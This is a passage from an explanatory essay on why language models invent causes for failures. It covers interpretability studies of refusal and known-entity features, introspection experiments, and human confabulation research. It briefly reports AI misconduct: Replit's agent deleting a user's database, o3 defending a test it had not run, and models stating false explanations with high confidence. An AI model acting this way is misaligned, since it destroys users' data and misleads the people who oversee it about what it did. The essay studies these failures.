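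On this view, a model can be good at weighing evidence and still fabricate when it has none. Its skill affects the answer only if it has evidence to weigh and treats "the evidence doesn't settle it" as an acceptable conclusion. Zhu and Pu's tests suggest that whether a model accepts that conclusion depends partly on its default behaviour, since their instruction to withhold unsupported answers helped three of the five models but gave them no new information about the failure.

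## How a model registers that it lacks knowledge, and when this fails

A model that names a cause without evidence may have no internal signal that it lacks the evidence, or it may have the signal and answer anyway. The small model trained on Classical Chinese was a mild example of the second case, since it assigned lower probability to invented events than to real ones but wrote about both in the same way. Researchers have looked for such a signal in modern assistants, mostly using questions about people, places and other named things.

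### Training a model to estimate what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model an extra output for the probability that it could answer a question correctly, which they called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 30 times, with 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

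On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.864. This means that if you pick one question the model can usually answer and one it usually can't, P(IK) is higher for the first about 86% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model was trained to predict P(IK) only on trivia, and its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on completing stories.

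The estimate also changed with the context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only from questions without added text. Ideally, an assistant's confidence that it can explain a failed upload would also rise when the user attaches a log.

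But a log may not contain the answer, as the rodeo article did. In a related test with math problems, irrelevant hints lowered P(IK), while relevant but incorrect hints partly fooled the model.

P(IK) also measures the chance of being right, which can be high without any evidence. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with an example. If a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 picked a number at random, it would be right about three-quarters of the time and would seem to "know" the answer. Similarly, a model that always attributed failed uploads to their most common cause could get a high P(IK).

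P(IK) may also partly reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what the particular model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on questions that only A could answer and 40.8% on questions that only model B could answer. B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. So P(IK) did depend on what the particular model knew, but only slightly. The researchers had retrained the whole model to produce P(IK), so the experiment shows that a model can learn to make this estimate, but not that an ordinary assistant uses one when it answers.

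### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary assistant. The researchers broke this activity into features, which are patterns that become active when a particular idea or kind of text appears. They then traced which features raised or lowered the probability of the next word.

One question put to Haiku was which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. It answered "pickleball" when run as a plain text predictor, without the assistant format, but as an assistant it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

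Anthropic's researchers traced the apology to "can't answer" features. Any question put to the assistant activates them, so Haiku tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. Features for sport push the model towards naming a sport, but in this case they are too weak to overcome it.

When the question mentions Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activate a group of "known answer" features. This group suppresses the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

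This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku declined to answer.

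The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly:

- When they boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.
- When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- When they suppressed them strongly enough in the Karpathy question, it eventually declined to answer.
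- When they boosted the features for unfamiliar names in the Jordan question, it still answered.

The last result doesn't fit the account, and the other changes needed boosts much larger than the features' natural activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose to present prompts on which their method worked well. Even if the account is right, they could not tell whether Haiku has real knowledge of what it knows or just guesses from how familiar a name is.

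### Known and unknown names in smaller models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong. One feature was active for known names, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for unknown names, such as the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

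They then asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time. Removing that feature from the model greatly reduced refusals, while boosting the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The boosts were about twice the size of the model's own activity at that point.

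The researchers found these features using Gemma before post-training, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining teaches a model to recognise names and that post-training connects this recognition to refusing. The "unknown" feature also made the model attend less to the name when recalling stored facts, so some of the extra refusals may have come from impaired recall.

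*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) looked for a more general pattern in Llama 3 8B. The researchers wrote eight kinds of question, on subjects such as celebrities, proteins, airports and law, about both real and invented things. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish questions about real things from questions about invented ones, using the model's internal activity just before it answered. When trained on celebrities, the classifier was right 95.8% of the time on the other seven subjects. When trained on medical questions, it scored 51.2%, no better than chance, although classifiers trained on other subjects worked fairly well on medical questions.

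Adjusting the model's activity along the same pattern changed its answers. Llama listed headaches and facial pain when asked about the early signs of the nonexistent "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". With the adjustment, it replied that there was no such disorder. Moderate adjustments mostly left answers about real things intact, but very strong ones made the model forget real things too and produce incoherent text.

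### How the findings held up in 2026

A classifier that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether it will refuse or give a wrong answer might be relying only on clues in the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) controlled for this by training other classifiers to make the same prediction from the question alone, using its words, length, subject and any year it mentioned. Internal activity improved accuracy by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from noise.

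Qwen also behaved very differently from Haiku. It refused 147 of Kazei's 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about that period named a year. It never refused any of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. It therefore answered by default, and a recent date seems to have prompted refusals more than a gap in its knowledge did.

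Models that know about the same amount can differ in how readily they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both correctly described 38.8% of the things they were asked about. Llama invented descriptions for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often.

Later experiments also give reasons for caution about results from boosting features. Kazei made every Qwen reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third went on to be one, and forcing the model to start with the same words worked equally well. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found that boosting a single feature did not make refusals any better targeted. Switching off 200 features raised the rate of wrong answers about known things from 62% to 77% and lowered the rate of correct ones from 8% to zero.

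The best evidence that models register missing information comes from *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. This setup resembles a failed upload much more closely than a question about an invented athlete does.

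Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score for a token that starts an abstention from the highest score for any other token:

Δ = highest answering score − highest abstaining score

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.811), so the models did register some difference between them. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

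Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers (stages of the computation), while those that promoted abstaining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. They conclude that these models fail because of poor control rather than lack of knowledge.

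The results only partly support this. Amplifying the abstaining components by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

A small network that read the components individually raised the accuracy of the decision to answer or decline from 69.2% to 81.4%, which is good evidence that the models had information they weren't using. But most of the gain came from answerable questions, where the share wrongly declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the accuracy figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions wrongly answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. In many of the remaining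 cases, the signal may have been too weak to use.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. The network also improved accuracy there, by an average of 6.3 points on two new sets of questions. Both models are probably still far smaller than the leading commercial assistants.

### A hypothesis about familiar names

Most of the feature studies used unfamiliar names, but a question about a failure may not contain any. In "Why did the rollback fail on my database?", every word is familiar, and only the particular rollback is unknown. This suggests that familiar names and topics may suppress a model's "can't answer" signal even when the model has no information about the event, but none of these studies tested that hypothesis.

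Haiku's mistake about Karpathy is the closest observed case, and Grok's suspension would be a more extreme one. The model's training data probably included a great deal about Grok, X and Elon Musk, but it could not have included a suspension that happened that day.

Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature, in an earlier Gemma model, that was active on text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." Its activity before an answer also helped to predict whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732. So a model can represent missing information even when the text contains no unfamiliar name. The fire example, though, includes an explicit statement that the cause is unknown, while a user's question about an upload includes no such statement. Assistants also often notice a missing attachment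 even when every word in the request is familiar. Familiarity might therefore weaken the signal without eliminating it. "Database" is also an ordinary noun, so it may not affect a model in the same way as a famous person's name.

An experiment could test the hypothesis by varying familiarity and evidence separately. Researchers would write questions about failed rollbacks in a well-known database program and in an invented one, and each question would briefly describe what the program does. As in the log test proposed earlier, half of the questions would include a complete log and half an edited one that no longer identifies the cause. They would record the full replies and the activity of the "can't answer" and "known answer" features just before each reply.

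If the hypothesis is right, the model should fabricate more causes and show weaker "can't answer" activity with edited logs for the well-known program than with those for the invented one. Suppressing the "known answer" features should reduce fabrication without making the model decline to answer when the log is complete. To rule out general disruption as the explanation, the researchers would also suppress randomly chosen features by the same amount.

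If the two programs produced the same number of fabrications, familiarity would not be the problem. If the "can't answer" features were strongly active but the model still named a cause, the problem would be how the model uses the signal, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

### What a reader can tell from the reply

Even if a model registers its ignorance, the user normally sees only the reply. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that nobody can reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications from the text alone. They asked models from four families to state their confidence in their answers. This stated confidence distinguished correct answers from fabrications with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. Chance would give 0.5, so the models tended to state higher confidence when they were fabricating. Mason and Anand don't report how many questions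 this test used.

Taken at face value, this result is awkward for the paper's argument, because a reader who trusted the less confident answers more would score between 0.64 and 0.72 using only the text. The reversal might not hold for other questions and models.

Mason and Anand also prove two theorems. For the first, they define an honest model as one that, with probability at least 1 − ε, answers correctly if the question has an answer and abstains if it doesn't. Their example is a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The study exists in one possible world but not in another, and a model that sees only the question must respond with the same probabilities in both. To be honest in both, it would have to give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε and also abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. Those probabilities add up to at least 180% when ε is 0.1, and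 to more than 100% whenever ε is below 0.5, so the model can't be honest in both worlds.

The mathematics is sound, but the definition of honesty is too demanding because it requires a model to give the right answer whenever one exists, even if the model can't access it. If the cause of a failed upload is in a log that the model can't read, "I can't see the log, so I don't know" counts as dishonest under this definition. Most people would call that reply honest, and a model could give it in both worlds. The theorem therefore does not show that models have to fabricate.

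The second theorem concerns a supervisor who rewards a model's answers but can't feasibly check them. If a true explanation and a fabricated one look the same to the supervisor, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the model to tell them apart. This is a problem for a human rater who reads "Your upload failed because the server timed out" and has no logs. But the theorem assumes that the supervisor doesn't know what evidence the model had. A supervisor who has removed the log, as OpenAI removed content when it trained gpt-5-thinking, can penalise any answer that states a definite cause.

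Mason and Anand propose entropy as a better signal than text. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for the length of the reply and no more than 0.70 for any feature of the text.

The practical difference was smaller. Without any checking, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable. Checking 30% of them raised this to 90.2% when entropy was used to choose which ones to check, and to 87.6% when length was used. Checking a random 30% would have raised it to about 83%, if every check fixed any error it found.

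Entropy can also be misleading, because the models had lower entropy when they invented an academic citation than when they gave a real one. The paper is inconsistent about other fabrications. One figure caption describes plausible fabrications as high in entropy, while another describes fabricated replies as lower in entropy.

The three causes of failed uploads in the earlier worked example show why entropy does not measure evidence. If the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy of its choice is about 1.5 bits, which a monitoring tool might flag. If dropped connections were far more common, and the probabilities were therefore 95%, 3% and 2%, the entropy would be only about 0.3 bits, and the reply could pass as well supported. In either case, a user who knew that the model had no logs could reject "Your connection dropped" as unsupported without access to the model's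 internal activity.

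## What people and models can report about the causes of their own behaviour

Psychologists have doubted for half a century that people can look inward and find the reasons for what they do, although people generally assume they can. An assistant that answers in the first person invites the same assumption about itself. When Jason Lemkin asked Replit's agent why it had deleted his database, the question looked easier than one about a distant server because at least part of the cause lay inside the model. The psychologists' experiments on people show what a fair test of a model's self-reports has to rule out.

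### The chicken and the shovel

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The halves can then no longer exchange visual information. Each half processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half also controls speech.

In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test that he and Joseph LeDoux gave to one of these patients. They showed a picture of a bird's foot to the patient's left hemisphere and a picture of a snowstorm to the right, then asked the patient to choose matching pictures from a set. The right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the foot, and the left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snowstorm. They then asked the patient why the left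 hand was pointing to the shovel.

The half of the patient's brain that could answer had seen no snow, but the patient replied at once. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes the start of the reply, "Oh, that's simple", after which the patient explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. *Creative brains* points out that the patient did not say "I don't know", although that answer was available. Gazzaniga called the faculty that produces such answers the interpreter.

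The experiment is persuasive because the researchers had supplied the cause themselves. They knew that the snow explained why the patient chose the shovel, and that the patient could not say so. The patient made up an explanation from what was visible, much as a model given only the time of a failed upload might attribute the failure to heavy afternoon traffic.

The two halves of a split brain are not completely cut off from each other. *Visual integration across fixation* reports growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view, whether they respond in words or with either hand. This doesn't contradict the shovel result, because a patient can know that something appeared on the left without knowing that it was a snowstorm.

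Gazzaniga also describes a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20%, in random order. People look for a pattern and guess right only 68% of the time, but they would be right 80% of the time if they always pressed the top button. Guessing "top" on a random 80% of turns would also give 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that names each cause as often as its training text does loses accuracy in the same way. In the earlier example with three causes of failed uploads, it would be right in 38% of the cases where it named a cause, compared with 50% if it always named the connection.

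### Reasons for ordinary choices

People with intact brains also explain choices whose causes they have not observed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which researchers had influenced people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, volunteers did a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks, and then had to repeat it. Some heard that the research was very important, and others heard only that the experimenter was curious. The volunteers given the weaker reason for continuing learned better the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, apparently because they had decided that the shocks were not so bad. Yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the other group did.

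In the best-known example, researchers posing as market researchers asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

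Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what causes what. Shoppers believe that people choose stockings for their quality, so they think of quality as a reason and not position. These beliefs are often correct. Someone who says "I jumped because the door slammed" is probably right, but a bystander could give the same explanation without knowing what that person was thinking. A correct explanation therefore shows introspection only if a bystander would not have guessed the cause.

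Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual interpretations are too sceptical because they misidentify what introspection is supposed to observe. A shopper who says "these felt softer" may be reporting a real feeling accurately and be wrong only about what caused it. Also, with four identical pairs, about a quarter of shoppers would have picked the one on the right even if position had no effect, so any individual who denied that position mattered could have been correct.

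Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided the statistical problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

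Participants noticed the switch on the spot in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including switches they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to how often they noticed. Many participants justified a choice they had not made, and some cited a feature that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so participants sometimes still gave their real reason after the switch.

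Three raters who did not know which choices had been switched scored the explanations for certainty, detail and emotion. The scores for real and switched choices did not differ. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people may also confabulate about their real choices, but the data can't show whether they do. Still, someone who heard only the explanations could not have used the speaker's confidence to identify the false ones.

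### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Clinicians see more severe cases. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* describes a 73-year-old man with serious memory problems after a stroke. The aides at his nursing home called him "a liar and a troublemaker" because he made up stories about the staff.

In 1987, Michael Kopelman studied confabulation in patients with Alzheimer's disease and with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows heavy drinking. He distinguished provoked confabulations, which are fairly brief wrong answers to direct questions, from spontaneous ones, which are elaborate, confident and unprompted. According to Psychiatric Times, provoked confabulations resemble the mistakes healthy people make when trying to remember something after a long delay.

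Spontaneous and provoked confabulation may be separate disorders rather than stronger and milder forms of one. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996) studied 16 patients with amnesia. They classified patients who had ever acted on a false story as spontaneous confabulators, and they measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words that patients added in a word-learning test. They found that each kind could occur without the other.

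*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns Kopelman's description into three measurements for language models. It uses low entropy in the model's choice of words as a sign of confident delivery, a ratio to measure elaboration, and the gap between the model's stated and actual confidence as a sign of failed self-monitoring. The study applied these measurements to 200 answers that a small model with 1.5 billion parameters gave to trivia questions.

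With step-by-step reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them (29% were classed as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked). With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without it. The automatic labels agreed reasonably well with 50 that people had assigned by hand (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The model is tiny, and a larger one with more knowledge might behave differently.

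The clinical labels also fit the study's answers only loosely. Every answer responded to a direct question, so a clinician would call them all provoked. In the study, "spontaneous" describes only a confident, elaborate style. Schnider and colleagues' criterion, whether the patient acts on the story, may suit AI agents better. An agent that wrongly blames a restart for an outage wastes an engineer's time, and it may cause another outage if it then rewrites the restart procedure.

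### How far the comparison goes

Chacón Sartori calls a model's ungrounded explanation a "structural analog" of confabulation, and the comparison is sound. In the shovel experiment, a fluent speaker could see what had happened but not why, and gave a reason that fitted what was visible. A support bot is in the same position when a customer reports being logged out. o3 was also in this position when it defended a test it had never run after the system had removed its earlier reasoning.

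The split-brain patient had lost a working connection, but a chatbot that cannot see a company's server logs may never have had one. The model may be working exactly as its developers built it, so the passers-by with the stockings, who had nothing wrong with them, are a better comparison in this respect.

Patients also have a past to misremember. Schnider and colleagues mention a theory that patients who confabulate mix up when remembered events took place. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) points out that a model has no life story, so anything it says about its childhood or volunteer work must be false. When a user described a personal experience and invited the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model invented a past of its own on about 40% of turns. In conversations that did not invite this, the rate was close to zero. An instruction could remove the behaviour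 in the model, but would probably not stop a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome from confabulating.

Models also differ from people in how they learn to explain themselves. A model learns from people's explanations and from whatever its developers reward, and the developers can change those rewards. The research on people shows that fluent explanation doesn't require access to the cause, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to stop a model from giving explanations without that access.

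### A sum done one way and described another

The Anthropic study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal also found that the model misdescribed its own arithmetic. When the researchers gave it 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the answer, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

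Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict this. Haiku described the method people usually give, which must appear many times in its training text. Nobody had written down the method it really used, because that method emerged during training.

Haiku's answer was correct, so the false description did no harm. If the sum had been wrong, an engineer who believed the description would have looked for a mistake in carrying, even though Haiku hadn't used carrying. If Haiku had written out the school method before answering, its description might have been accurate, because the written steps would have been in its context and could have shaped the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites misdescribed calculations as one way models' reports about themselves are inaccurate.

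### Evidence that models have some access to themselves

Haiku's failure to describe one computation doesn't show that models can never report on themselves. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) discuss several studies that found some ability to do so, but are sceptical of the strongest conclusions.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each feature. A model might learn to give a flat's size four times as much weight as its location. It could not work out those weights from what people usually want in a flat, so the test avoids the problem with the slammed door. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another, where 1 would be a perfect match. The reports therefore contained real information, but left more than two-thirds of the variation in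 the actual weights unexplained. The researchers also note that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

Binder and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, but perhaps only because it could try out the question and see what it would answer. People can likewise predict that they would choose tea over coffee by imagining the choice, without knowing why they prefer tea.

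In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered models' internal states directly. In one example, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activity as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text, which left a pattern that stood for capitals. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model reported one, and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

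When Lindsey injected the pattern for a concept at a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept correctly about 20% of the time. Other models did so less often, and Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. Opus 4.1 also said that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey could confirm that the model had noticed the injection and named the concept correctly, but not that this extra detail described anything.

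Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with switched photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model disowned the word as an accident, whereas most people in the photograph experiment did not reject the switched photograph. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. It was apparently checking its earlier internal state as well as the transcript. Of these results, this one is closest to the question Lemkin asked. A model may have some basis for telling a user whether it meant to do something, but it would need much more to explain why.

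### What an outside observer could work out

A model's report about itself is most useful when it contains something a careful reader could not have worked out from the transcript, but several reports that seem successful contain nothing of this kind.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Comșa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that Song and colleagues then asked models to write either a "crazy" sentence or a "factual" one. The models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature at least as accurately as the model that had written the sentence.

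The dispute is partly about how to define introspection. An accurate temperature report meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition, because the temperature affects the sentence and so helps to cause the report. Song and colleagues also require the model to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their standard is more useful for deciding whether to believe a model, because the model's own estimate deserves no special weight if anyone could read the temperature off the sentence.

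Singh and colleagues applied a similar standard to an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about good and bad actions into two groups by the internal activity they produced in a model. The model was shown some examples from each group and asked to sort new sentences. It did well, but it could have done so without knowledge of its own activity, by noticing that one group described bad behaviour. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by a pattern of activity unrelated to right and wrong, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common group.

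They found the same weakness in a test of conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might know that Paris is the capital of France while a passage in its context says Rome. The model had to predict how strongly each answer figured in its internal activity, on a three-level scale. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the answer it had learned and 54% of the time about the answer in the passage. A simple classifier that was given only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%.

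These controls mean that the original experiments can't count as evidence that the models had access to their own states. They don't prove that the models lacked access, because a model that could have produced the same reports from other information may still have had access.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* removed the visible clues. Four open-weight models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score for each repetition based on their internal activity. Because the words never changed, a model could raise its score only by changing that activity, and none did so reliably. In one test, the activity became more positive over time whether the scores rewarded positive activity, rewarded negative activity or were random. However, the experiment tested control, and a model might be able to report on a state that it can't control.

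### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lindsey's injections leave no clue in the text, so Singh and colleagues accept that detecting one requires privileged access, but they question what the models detect. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my internal activity" and "something is unusual" were always true together, so a model that could recognise only the second would still pass. A simple rule that reports tampering whenever overall activity exceeds a threshold might also pass.

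Singh and colleagues separated the two with a condition they call "gaslight", in which the prompt alone pushes a model towards a concept and nobody alters its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two kinds of influence. Such a report may reflect something the model detected, but it isn't enough to conclude that an injection took place. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models because researchers outside Anthropic can't access their internal activity.

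Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether models that detect an injected concept can also identify it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models. The table gives each model's highest rate across layers, counting only coherent replies.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
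| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), so the models could often detect that something had happened. But their wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

Even the correct names may not have come from introspection. Injecting the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, whether or not it has recognised anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply, Qwen named the right concept much less often. Mentioning the concept word earlier in the conversation also improved naming more than it improved detection. Both results suggest that the models detect a disturbance and name the concept through different mechanisms.

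The detection rates should be read with some caution, because Qwen also affirmed implausible claims. At one of the settings that worked well, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent trials. At that layer, it reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it affirmed either of these claims, and Lederman and Mahowald treat the difference as real detection. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

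Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can detect that something has happened but invent an account of what it was. A model that detects only that something has happened could still answer honestly, "I notice something unusual, but I can't tell what it is." The prompt did not encourage that answer, because it was a question about what the thought contained. A user who asks "Why did you delete that?" also encourages a specific answer.

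### Training models to explain their own computation

If models don't naturally describe their own workings, training might teach them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing tools for analysing models to answer questions about the models' workings, then fine-tuned models to give those answers. Some questions were about what kind of text activates a particular feature. Others were about how a model's answer would change if someone replaced part of its internal activity or deleted part of the prompt. The questions about deletion are the closest to asking why a model gave an answer, because if removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer, the hint was one of the causes.

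A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing the original model's features. Qwen3 8B, with the same training, scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 after an extra step that translated the smaller model's activity into a form closer to its own. The models were also scored on activity taken from natural text, where 100 would mean that their descriptions predicted the activity perfectly. The trained copy scored 50, Qwen3 8B scored 21, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 13, or 34 with the extra step. Without training, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 40 on the features, even when the researchers took the best of five attempts. The model therefore needed training to explain itself well, and once trained, it did so better than the larger model.

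Being similar to the model whose features are explained may matter more than being the same model, though. The previous version, Llama 3 8B, described Llama 3.1's features just as well, with a score of 77. The researchers also gave each feature to the explaining model as an input. Decoding a pattern supplied this way is easier for a model than observing one in itself while it works on something else.

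In the main experiments of *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read a text and then report an internal value, such as how active one neuron had been at a certain word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the true values. But when the researchers replaced the value while the model was running, the reports often failed to change with it. The models had learned to estimate the value from other clues instead of reading it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

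The bystander who explains why someone jumped is doing much the same thing. An accurate report can come from a good guess, and training that rewards only accuracy gives a model no reason to prefer looking to guessing. Tang and colleagues therefore replaced values during training as well and used a combined penalty:

L = w · L_end + (1 − w) · L_int + β · L_KL

L_end is the error in reporting natural values, L_int is the error in reporting replaced ones, and w sets their relative weight. L_KL measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour, and β sets the weight of that term. A model that estimates a neuron's activity from the text has a low L_end but a high L_int, because a value chosen at random can't be inferred from the text.

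This removed most of the bypass, and the reports of natural values stayed as accurate or became slightly more accurate. The ability did not carry over to neurons or layers outside the training, so each one needs its own training data. Reporting the activity of one neuron in a small model is also very different from reporting the reasons for a decision in a large one. The study gives a good reason to distrust any self-explaining model that researchers have tested only for accuracy.

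### What perfect introspection would leave out

If training of this kind eventually succeeded completely, a model could read and report every step of its own computation. Haiku could describe how it had really added 36 and 59, and Replit's agent could tell Lemkin which parts of its context had made the destructive command more likely. The agent might report, for example, that the empty query results had a large effect and the code freeze almost none. That would be far more useful to Replit's engineers than hearing that the agent had panicked.

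The failed upload, the lost Cursor sessions and Grok's suspension all had causes outside the model, so even this ability would not have revealed them. Grok's internal activity would have been the same whether X suspended it over Gaza or by mistake, unless X had put a notice in Grok's context.

Introspection could still have improved both answers. A bot that could trace its claim about "one device per subscription" might have found that it came from how subscriptions usually work, not from anything about Cursor. It could then have told the customer that it was guessing.

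## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

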